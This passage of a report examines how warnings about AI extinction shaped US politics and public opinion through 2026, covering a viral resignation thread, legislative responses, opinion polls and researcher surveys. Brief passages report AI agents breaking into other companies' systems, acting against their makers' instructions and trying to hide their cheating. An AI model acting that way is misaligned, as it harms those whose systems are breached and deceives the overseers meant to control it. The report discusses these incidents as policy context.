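| Require an off-switch in AI systems | Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Yes, Lieu was already promoting the bill | Still under discussion in December |
| Test models for catastrophic risks | Sen. Amy Klobuchar, in talks with Cruz | Yes, senators were discussing it in July | Talks stalled in September |
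| Create a select committee on AI | Lieu, Rep. Bill Foster, Sen. Ruben Gallego | Yes, in the House: Lieu and Foster had met the Democratic leader the week before | Undecided; some incoming committee heads object |
| Hold a special session | Luna | No | House leaders showed no urgency |

Lieu called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" for passing his off-switch bill. Several members used the thread as fresh support for something they already wanted.

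Sanders had a different reason for his proposal, which he announced five days before the thread. He cited the Hugging Face attack and said it was irresponsible to let companies continue if their own leaders admitted they were losing control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. The day after his announcement, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to coordinate the pace of their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot", the term Coxon used four days later.

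### The dissenters

President Trump told reporters on 10 September that the idea of AI wiping out humanity did not worry him. According to The Indian Express, he feared that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it lost the race. He had earlier spoken in favour of off-switches, but he was more concerned about losing to China than about losing control of AI, as Vance had been in Rome.

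Some Democrats were also unconvinced. Speaking anonymously, one senior member of a House committee told Axios about Coxon: "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker thought that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility, but supported a select committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject. Moran, who had co-sponsored the off-switch bill with Lieu, wanted AI to "flourish" and called for prudent policymaking.

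Others questioned Coxon's independence. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in the Hindustan Times, Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared posts in which people asked whether he had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon replied that the decision to leave was his own. A coordinated campaign would not explain why Hubinger, who still worked for the company, publicly agreed with him.

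The writer Cal Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. It had not happened. The example is a good reason to doubt precise dates from insiders, including Coxon's 2027. It is less relevant to Hubinger's estimate, which covered ten years and put the odds heavily in favour of survival. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained, more practically, that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

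### Why this warning spread

Other insiders had left and warned publicly about AI before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton did so in 2023, with far more authority. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their reach with Coxon's. The July letter is another useful comparison because it came so soon before Coxon's warning.

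| Warning | Were the AI break-ins public? | Did a majority oppose data centres? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | No | No | 6.1 million views |
| Sharma, February 2026 | No | Opinion was turning | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes, for one week | Yes | 1,134 signatures at launch |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes, for seven weeks | Yes | Over 150 million views in two days |

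X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so view counts overstate how many people read it. Even so, Coxon's thread had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's and 25 times as many as Leike's.

Coxon's standing as a builder of AI cannot account for that gap, since Leike and Sharma had the same standing. Coxon was also fairly junior and, by Axios' count, had been at Anthropic for only four months. Hubinger's agreement was more unusual, because he was a serving head of research putting a number on the chance that his employer's product would kill everyone. KSL reports that the thread gained attention after he replied. Seniority matters only together with what people are willing to say, however. The July letter's signatories, including Amodei himself, were much more senior, but they asked for tools to pace development, while Coxon and Hubinger spoke of everyone dying.

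Brevity probably helped Coxon's thread too. Cruz could read all of it in a couple of minutes, while few members of Congress have time for Amodei's essays. The one he published in January, on the dangers of AI, runs to 20,000 words. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings. Another, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opens by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. But brevity probably wasn't enough by itself, because Leike's and Sharma's posts and the July letter were also short.

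The break-ins fit the timing better. They happened after Leike's and Sharma's posts and before Coxon's, and they gave lawmakers a real case of AI agents acting against their makers' instructions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, mentioned models "breaking out of their labs" in her response to Coxon. But the July letter came out a week after the news broke and produced no similar alarm, possibly because people learned only later how large the attack had been. By September they knew that over a thousand agents had taken part and had tried to hide their cheating.

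Public anger over data centres had been building for longer. Lichtenberg, citing three organisations that track the subject, dates the shift to February and March 2026, when opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Fortune says it used generative AI as a research tool for his article. In the first quarter local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building.

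This anger gave politicians of both parties a reason to stand up to AI companies, and the election was eight weeks away when Coxon posted. The anger explains why so many were ready to respond to him, but not why they talked about extinction that week. Voters who oppose data centres complain mostly about electricity bills and noise, and their anger was already strong in July.

Chance may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so more people repeat it. A cascade can start with something as trivial as the hour of a post or who shares it first. It can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the thread's reach is not evidence for or against Coxon's being right.

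The comparison with Sharma suggests that the break-ins and perhaps the data centres mattered a great deal, since the two men worked for the same company and resigned in much the same way seven months apart. The comparison with the July letter suggests that blunt wording, Hubinger's reply and luck also mattered. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each contributed. Sanders would have proposed his ban anyway, and the Senate would have kept arguing about catastrophic risks. But without Coxon and Hubinger, Cruz would probably not have discussed human extinction on daytime television that Wednesday.

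### What survived the autumn

The bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic risks lost momentum within weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill by 15 September. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled and that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

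That day Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. Under the voluntary accord, companies would have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their work. Trump called this "self-policing". The accord leaves room for later regulation, and the companies kept building more advanced models.

Sanders and Casar had introduced their bills on 23 and 24 September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which would work in three stages:

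1. Congress would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.
2. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, generally one that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, until the department had a full staff and had made safety rules.
3. A permanent ban would then cover superintelligence itself. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

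The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The first part is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and the second to his idea of existential risk. The drafters may not have read his book, since the Future of Life Institute and many others use the same terms. Either way, the ideas had reached a bill with criminal penalties. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that, in practice, regulators would have to decide when a system's abilities were broad enough to count.

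In October Sanders wrote about the history of these ideas in a column for *The Atlantic*. The Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), reports that he blamed transhumanism, the once marginal movement in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky started out. He pointed to a new post in which Musk again likened people to a biological boot loader. In 2014 Musk had hoped that people were more than that, but Sanders took the new post to mean that Musk now saw humanity as a mere step towards digital superintelligence.

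Sanders had urged candidates to talk about superintelligence during the campaign, but voters had more to say about data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't measure how many voters were thinking about extinction. Local ballot measures to restrict data centres provide more specific evidence. Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 that passed, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, counts about 33 out of 45. Landes attributes those votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

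Congress showed the same preference. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres, while the superintelligence ban stayed in committee. Some politicians take up both causes. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development.

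Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI in November, but Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees made no sense (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select committee that would take over part of their work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new group that did form, an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after AI incidents. Two of its three chairs, Moran and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, had responded publicly to Coxon's posts.

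Trahan was also rewriting her bill on frontier models. The new version would make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI systems. Coxon, Hubinger and the July letter had all emphasised the danger of this practice. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

By 4 December several bills and drafts were circulating, some with bipartisan support, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules. A new group, Irreplaceable, had just begun a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. It took the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as its model. Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and said he would reintroduce his bill when the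 new Congress meets in January.

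## What the public reads and believes

Several surveys and a few experiments address the dangers of AI more directly than the November 2026 exit poll did. They suggest that Americans have become warier of AI since 2021 and that many people think extinction is possible, though few call it their biggest worry. Reading a handful of alarming headlines makes people slightly more worried about catastrophe, but the main experiments did not measure whether the worry lasted.

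### What newspapers print

Far more people meet the argument about superintelligence in the news than in a book, so researchers have tried to measure what the news contains. The longest count, published in 2017, covers three decades of the *New York Times*. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who convened the Asilomar panel, collected paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid online workers to rate how hopeful or fearful each one was. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found a marked rise in interest in AI after 2009 and more positive than negative coverage, though it included concerns about control and ethics.

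That rise began five years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so his book cannot have started it. The count ends before the letters of 2023.

According to Brauner and colleagues, Sanguinetti and Palomo used an "AI anxiety index" to score newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. After the launch, there were more headlines about AI and they were more negative. The news often presented AI as opaque, autonomous and beyond human control, which is close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's framing. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in the later period, including any letters and resignations. That would require counting articles by week and coding each one for what prompted it.

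Coding news stories is also a problem, because "existential risk" can cover several different fears. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) is a study of the harms that news media in different countries report. Its "existential risk" category includes human extinction and AI that works against human interests, but also a loss of control that leads to war, cyber conflict or the use of nuclear weapons. A story about a faulty military system could therefore go in the same category as a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the category grew, a researcher would still have to read the articles to find out whether stories about superintelligence contributed to the growth.

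Judging by Google searches, a rough guide to what readers do after they see the news, one teenager's death prompted more interest in AI regulation than any of the famous texts on AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

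The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Google scales each chart to its highest point, so one large peak makes everything before it look flat. Someone frightened by Hinton's resignation might also have searched for his name, or "will AI kill us", instead of either phrase. Trippenbach and his co-authors call search data illustrative but limited, and would prefer surveys repeated over several years.

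### Worry about AI in general

Pollsters can measure a trend only by repeating the same question. The Pew Research Center has the longest American series on AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) extends it to June 2025 with a sample of about 5,000 adults. Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated a question from the year before. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), from Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, provides another pair of American results, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints a series by the polling company Ipsos from 30 countries.

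| Series | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Kennedy and colleagues | More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI | 37% in 2021 | 50% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| Fathom | More concerned than excited | 30% | 33% a year later |
| Fathom | More excited than concerned | 32% | 36% a year later |
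| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks | 2022 | Up by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain by 2025 |

Levels of concern differ so much between polls that question wording must matter. Half of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited, but only a third of Fathom's were, in the same country and year. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of such polls by GovAI, a British institute on AI governance, finds mixed evidence on whether opinion is becoming more positive or negative.

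Pew's series is the most useful for judging the texts' influence because of when concern rose. Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited went from 38 to 52 percent. Those months included the first wave of ChatGPT users, the release of GPT-4, both open letters, Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME* and Hinton's resignation. Any of these could have contributed, and the poll cannot separate their effects. The share then stayed at about half for the two years in which Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, so Pew's data shows no sign that either text alarmed the general public.

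Quinnipiac's 11-point rise looks like better evidence that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raised public concern, because the book and the *Statement on Superintelligence* both came out between the two readings. But Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and someone who fears extinction at some unknown date might still find AI useful now. Anger over data centres was also growing by March 2026. The share who gave no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38 to 34, so in net terms most of the new pessimists came from the undecided.

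In surveys with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes to AI cooled that year, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. Young adults had become more sceptical of AI's overall impact, of how businesses use it and of its effect on jobs. The improvement had followed the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction were on front pages. In Europe, too, the Ipsos figures show more optimism in 2025 than before ChatGPT. Public concern evidently doesn't rise every time prominent people say that AI could kill everyone.

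### Agreeing with a warning and ranking it first

These questions are all about AI in general. When pollsters ask specifically about extinction, the answers depend heavily on whether respondents have to choose between dangers.

Before the Bletchley summit, the British polling firm Public First asked people whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, wording nearly identical to the Center for AI Safety's statement. Forty-eight percent agreed and 12 percent disagreed. Agreeing required nothing further of respondents, and the question grouped AI with two dangers that hardly anyone would call trivial. The result is good evidence that few people in Britain found the idea offensive or absurd, but it does not reliably show that 48 percent were worried.

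People seldom pick AI when asked to rank dangers. In a survey that the online reference site Longterm Wiki attributes to the research group Rethink Priorities, 4 percent of Americans named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent who named nuclear war. The site also puts the share who bring up existential risk without prompting at 12 percent. These figures are second-hand, but they agree with better-documented ones. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

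Extinction is only one of many concerns people have about AI. For *What's scaring people about AI?*, on the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 of them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated well above the rest, which were close together. Fifty-five percent of respondents were highly concerned about AI's effect on society, while only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society. Political alignment did not significantly affect how concerned people were, which may help explain why Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, both wrote to Altman about the same attack.

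By the following summer, AI ranked higher in one poll than it had in Seismic's. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a Public First poll in at least 15 countries, rich and poor, in which AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The question and the countries were different from Seismic's, so the two polls don't establish a trend. AI's higher rank is also little evidence of concern about superintelligence, since people may rank AI highly only because they worry about jobs.

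### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

One statistic seems to contradict much of this. In 2026 an argument circulated online that campaigners should stop talking about extinction, partly because public concern about losing control of AI had supposedly fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The figures were attributed to the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. If they were right, concern would have fallen sharply during the two years when warnings about advanced AI were most frequent.

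Seismic's own publications do not support the claimed fall in concern. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, does not list any such fall among its key findings. The figure of 67 percent appears there only as the share of parents who would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with an AI. Four months later Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cited the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady", at around 60 percent. They were arguing that talk of extinction fails to mobilise people, but they did not mention a halving of concern, which would have been the strongest figure in their paper.

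The release also describes a single round of interviews, so a figure from two years earlier would have had to come from another survey, perhaps with different wording or in different countries. A change in how researchers count the answers can produce a large fall by itself. *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, by the polling firm Verasight, reports that 85 percent of 1,509 Americans surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about this loss. That total includes the 27 percent who were "somewhat" concerned. Counting only those who were "very" or "extremely" concerned would lower it to 58 percent, a difference nearly as large as the supposed fall.

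The drop from 67 to 36 percent should not be treated as a trend unless both questions are available and have the same wording and cut-off. The steadier figure of around 60 percent is not a trend either, because Trippenbach and colleagues drew it from various polls, including one by the British government in 2023.

### Five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiment on warnings about AI. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested critics' 2023 objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

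Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024: one with 3,000 Americans in February, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and one with 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics but the quality of the writing would be the same.

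Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so the second study asked about each separately. The third asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

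| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
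| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted their P values upwards because, with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

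The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, but it came from only five headlines. Ratings rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, about 7 percent of the distance from bottom to top. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about half as large relative to the scale's length and could easily have been due to chance.

The evidence mostly goes against the critics' claim about distraction. In the first study, the extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI lowered their opinion of it. The only result in the critics' favour is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, the largest change in the table. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and the third study, which was larger, found no such fall. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude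 that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the one in their paper's title.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is odd if one of them threatens humanity. Perhaps they found it hard to judge how bad an outcome would be separately from how unlikely they thought it was. If so, telling them that extinction would be terrible is unlikely to move them much, and campaigners would do better to explain why it might happen.

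In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate about the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments support him for individual readers. But legislators have limited time, whereas people answering a questionnaire can rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals from current risks, but leaves open how such talk affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

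Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret because researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to groups. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment in AI and that the faster development then frightened people, which is a simpler explanation than critics' claim that talk of extinction caused the investment. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In November 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for this work. It is unclear whether they would have given more or less without the statement.

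### Which warnings people would act on

Campaigners need people to act on their worries. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

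The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times with different sets, so they saw each message three or four times on average. Because people can't rate every message highly, the method separates messages that would all score high on an ordinary scale.

Jobs came first on average. Messages about children also did very well, whatever the wording. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and inequality and mental health scored lower. The mental health score was pulled down by one unpopular message, in which somebody says that an AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Existential risk had the lowest score of all. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and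 fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are relative, so they show that messages about extinction were less compelling than messages about jobs, but not that the extinction messages had no effect. The test did not record whether anyone contacted a representative. It also included only three messages about extinction, a small sample of the ways to talk about it. The test took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, when an AI escaping its makers was still hypothetical for most people.

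Trippenbach and his co-authors offer three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They suggest that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches the public's attention and then sets off these defences, so most people dismiss it. They admit that the theories come from other subjects and that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to AI. The third reason doesn't fit Clearer Thinking's respondents well, since they worried more about society than about themselves. It also doesn't fit the audience at Soares's talk at Harvard well, since newcomers there became more worried, though they had chosen to come.

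The team had a stake in the result. Two authors are from Seismic, one works for the campaign agency Blue State, and one works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand protection from it. They plan to mobilise people over jobs and children, then steer that pressure towards safety tests, audits and liability laws that would also help against a catastrophe. Seismic was already promoting relationships and jobs as the public's main concerns in July, three months before the message test. The test therefore supported a strategy that the foundation had already chosen, although the results could have contradicted it.

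A British trial with a stronger design reached a similar result for extinction. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab reported that it had randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage motivated people most and human extinction least, with a score of 14 on an index that set the top harm at 100. Jobs scored 58, a much weaker result than in the American test. People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

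These results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction can make a person think catastrophe is more plausible and still leave them less inclined to sign a petition than a story about a data centre or a child would. The results also fit the success of the ballot measures against data centres in November 2026.

### Longer reading

The headlines and the test messages are far shorter than the works whose influence this report examines. They can state that AI might escape control, but they have no room to explain why a machine would resist being switched off or to answer a reader who thinks it would not.

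One experiment has used the texts themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts were each given one of four passages at random. P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. One passage was by Stuart Russell, one came from Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, and one came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. It is a better comparison than Hoes and Gilardi's control group, which read nothing, because it can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of reading anything about AI. But the passages were brief, and experts have usually encountered the ideas before.

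None of these experiments gave people a whole book. A book might be far more persuasive than five headlines, because it has room for the full argument and replies to objections, and people can discuss it with others during the days it takes to read. It might also be less persuasive, since readers have 200 pages in which to find a step that seems wrong, and many never finish.

The effect on belief may also fade. Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their Harvard audience immediately after the talk. A publisher or a campaign group could settle both questions fairly cheaply. It could recruit a few thousand people who want a free copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, send the book at once to a random half and to the others six months later, and survey everyone just before the second batch went out. Both groups would have lived through the same six months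 of AI news.

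## What researchers and lawmakers believe

No randomized experiment has tested how books about superintelligence affect members of Congress or AI researchers. The evidence on these two groups comes mainly from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2012, a survey of local officials in the United States, and an automated search of what members of Congress have said. The researchers' answers are the most useful for judging influence, because one team asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Over those eight years, researchers moved their forecast date for human-level AI about two decades earlier. Most of that change came between mid-2022 and late 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not change in that period.

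### Two rival polls

Bostrom helped to run one of the early surveys and used its results in *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller gave a short questionnaire to four groups: people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. About 170 replied, or 31 percent. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) reports a median forecast of a 50 percent chance that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18 percent, but the 29 who replied from the most-cited list put it at 8 percent. The largest group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, where people were already interested in the subject.

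Oren Etzioni thought this sample was too friendly to Bostrom, and in September 2016 he published his own poll in *MIT Technology Review*. He asked 193 AAAI fellows when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent said more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

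Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when researchers expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it was dangerous. Three quarters of the fellows who responded to his poll expected it eventually, and someone who expects it in forty years may still worry about it. The objection was fair, though the poll is still good evidence that few leading researchers thought superintelligence was close in 2016.

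### Four surveys by one team

Katja Grace, who had led the online reading group on *Superintelligence*, asked AI researchers both when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. She leads AI Impacts, a research project that has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered. Grace and her colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability was 20 percent for an "extremely good" outcome and 5 percent for an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction.

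From 2022 the team also asked what probability people put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team ran its newest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation. They appeared as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

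| Fieldwork | Researchers | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcomes | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure for the worst outcomes comes from the "extremely bad" question, and the later figures come from the extinction question. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer to each question was 5 percent.

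Kestin and Soares, who adapted the extinction question for their Harvard audience, noted that the 1,321 people who answered it in this form in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. A sceptic and a campaigner can therefore quote very different figures from the same answers. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

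Most people who were invited did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this made little difference. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as the whole group.

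She concedes that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and some written comments suggest that people were thinking of something less severe than extinction. The sample probably also includes too few researchers from frontier laboratories, which publish less at these conferences than they used to.

### How wording changes the answer

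Grace's team gave different versions of some questions to random subsets of people, and the differences were large.

- Naming a cause raised the estimate of catastrophe. One version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. That is only one way in which AI could end or disempower humanity, so the answer should be no higher than for AI in general. In 2023 the median was 10 percent, twice as high.
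- Asking about jobs instead of tasks gave much later dates. In 2023 researchers expected an even chance of machines that could do every task by 2047, but an even chance of machines that could do every occupation only by 2116. The two ought to arrive at about the same time, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ.
- Asking for a year gave earlier dates than asking for a probability. People who named the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance put it 17 years away. People who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

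Karger and colleagues found an even larger difference when they showed people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the odds of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than the percentages people gave otherwise. AI Impacts replies that only one study has observed this, and that a person who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 percent rather than 5. Portfolio reports that in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question, though a person can give a danger a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something else.

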